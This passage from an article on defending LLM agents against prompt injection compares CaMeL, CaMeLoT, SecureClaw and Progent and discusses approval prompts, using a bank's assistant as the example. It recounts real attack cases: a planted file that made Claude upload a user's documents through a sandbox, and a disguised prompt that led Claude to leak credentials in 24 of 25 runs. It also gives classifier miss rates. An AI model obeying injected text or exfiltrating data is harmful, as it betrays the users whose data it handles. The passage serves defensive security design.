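CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, addresses that remaining weakness. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values it would receive and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

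In the gym example, the bank's policy could deny any dispute whose payment number came from a model that had read merchants' text, unless the customer confirmed it. The policy applies whether or not the text contains an attack, so it doesn't depend on detecting one.

An ordinary sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, is less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message. An outsider reported a similar flaw in one of Anthropic's products. A planted file got Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the sandbox let the traffic through because the product needs to reach Anthropic's servers. The company now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential.

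CaMeL's policies check each call separately, as it happens. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs and can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a drastic step. In one test it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The team chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often that would matter. CaMeLoT can't replace checks made during the run, because some policies depend on facts that are available only then. It could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, and the other six depended on such facts.

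### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares three restrictive systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Progent checks tool calls against rules about permitted actions. SecureClaw keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next step after seeing the last result.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
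|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 59 of 97 (61%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 59 of 97 (61%) | 337 of 629 (54%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many harmless tasks as the other two. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other systems to the benchmark, which may have put them at a disadvantage. CaMeL may also have avoided some attacks only because, on tasks it failed, it stopped before reaching the planted text.

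The table has no results for an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many of the 68 unfinished tasks failed because of CaMeL's restrictions. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 cases, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted, which is a weakness of the planning model. Both blocked another 17 tasks for breaking a security rule. CaMeL alone failed to complete the other nine, and the team attributes most disagreements between the systems to CaMeL's checks during the run. CaMeL's restrictions therefore blocked between 17 and 26 harmless tasks, or 18% to 27% of the total. On the banking tasks, CaMeL completed only 6 of 16.

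Different models and adaptations may explain why CaMeL completed 49 tasks in one study and 29 in the other. CaMeL's performance also depends on how well its tools are documented. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write the program before it sees any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that CaMeL needed a full description of every tool's output to achieve reasonable results. Writing these descriptions is a modest one-time job for a bank with a few tools of its own, but it would be harder to do for an assistant that connects to whatever services its users choose.

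Benchmark attacks are also easier to stop than those of a determined attacker, who can adapt to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, adaptive attacks on one control outside the model succeeded less than 5% of the time. In earlier research, attacks on defences in the prompt or model had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

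### Asking a person to approve

The bank could let the assistant propose a dispute and ask the customer to approve it. This works only if the customer reads the request. Anthropic found that users of its coding assistant approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the high rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, but anyone who approves nearly every request is poorly prepared to catch the rare one they should reject.

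Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84% by putting the assistant in a sandbox where it could work without asking. It later added a classifier that automatically approves safer actions. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic treats it as an addition to the sandbox.

This suggests that the bank should ask customers for approval rarely, and only for actions that change something. The server should fill in the approval screen with the shop, date and amount from the bank's own records, because a model compromised by prompt injection could write a misleading summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden inside a message that otherwise looks right. A dispute form with three fixed fields leaves little room to hide data.

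### What restriction leaves untouched

If a customer gets the bank's assistant to explain how to forge identity papers, the harm is the text itself. Read-only access and data tracking don't limit it, because the attack needs no tool and no other customer's data. The bank still depends on the model's training and on filters.

Designs that restrict what the model writes can help a little. In one of the six patterns, the model turns the customer's question into a database lookup. The software then deletes the question, including the request about forged papers, and the model writes its answer from the lookup result alone. The model also can't respond to anything else the customer said, which makes the assistant poor at conversation.

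Restricting what a model can do doesn't stop it from revealing its system prompt, but does make the leak less useful. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's advice never to rely on hidden context as the only control over who may do what. The vendors propose detecting probing early to try to prevent the leak itself.

Separation and data tracking also depend on the user's request being safe to trust. CaMeL treats that request as trusted, which is a problem if a fraudster persuades a customer to paste in a prepared message. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network connections available to Claude would have helped, because the instructions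 came from the user.

### Which actions can tolerate a small success rate?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want harmful actions to be impossible once an agent has read untrusted text, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Anthropic accepts that some attacks will succeed, as long as the damage is limited, and argues that people give up more and more by not using capable agents. A filter can further reduce the share of attacks that succeed, but it will still miss some, so adding one doesn't settle this disagreement.

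The bank can decide much of this separately for each action. Suppose the assistant may refund fees of up to £40, the server enforces that limit and allows one refund per account each year, and 0.1% of attacks succeed. A thousand attacks would cost the bank about £40. Even if 6% of persistent attackers succeeded, a thousand of them would cost about £2,400, which may be less than the bank would pay staff to review every refund. Training and filters are good enough here because the server limits how much the bank can lose.

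The same 0.1% success rate is far too high if one successful attack exposes every customer's transactions. The attempts may also be related, because a merchant who finds wording that works can put it in thousands of payment descriptions, and many attacks would then succeed at once. The assistant doesn't need access to every customer's transactions to explain a fee, and no attack success rate that developers have reported is low enough to justify giving it that access.

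The choice is harder when the work requires broad access. An agent that sorts a manager's email has to read messages from strangers, see confidential ones and send replies. Removing any of these abilities makes the agent less useful. David C would advise against using a language model there if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, while Anthropic would look for a tighter boundary around the agent and deploy it.
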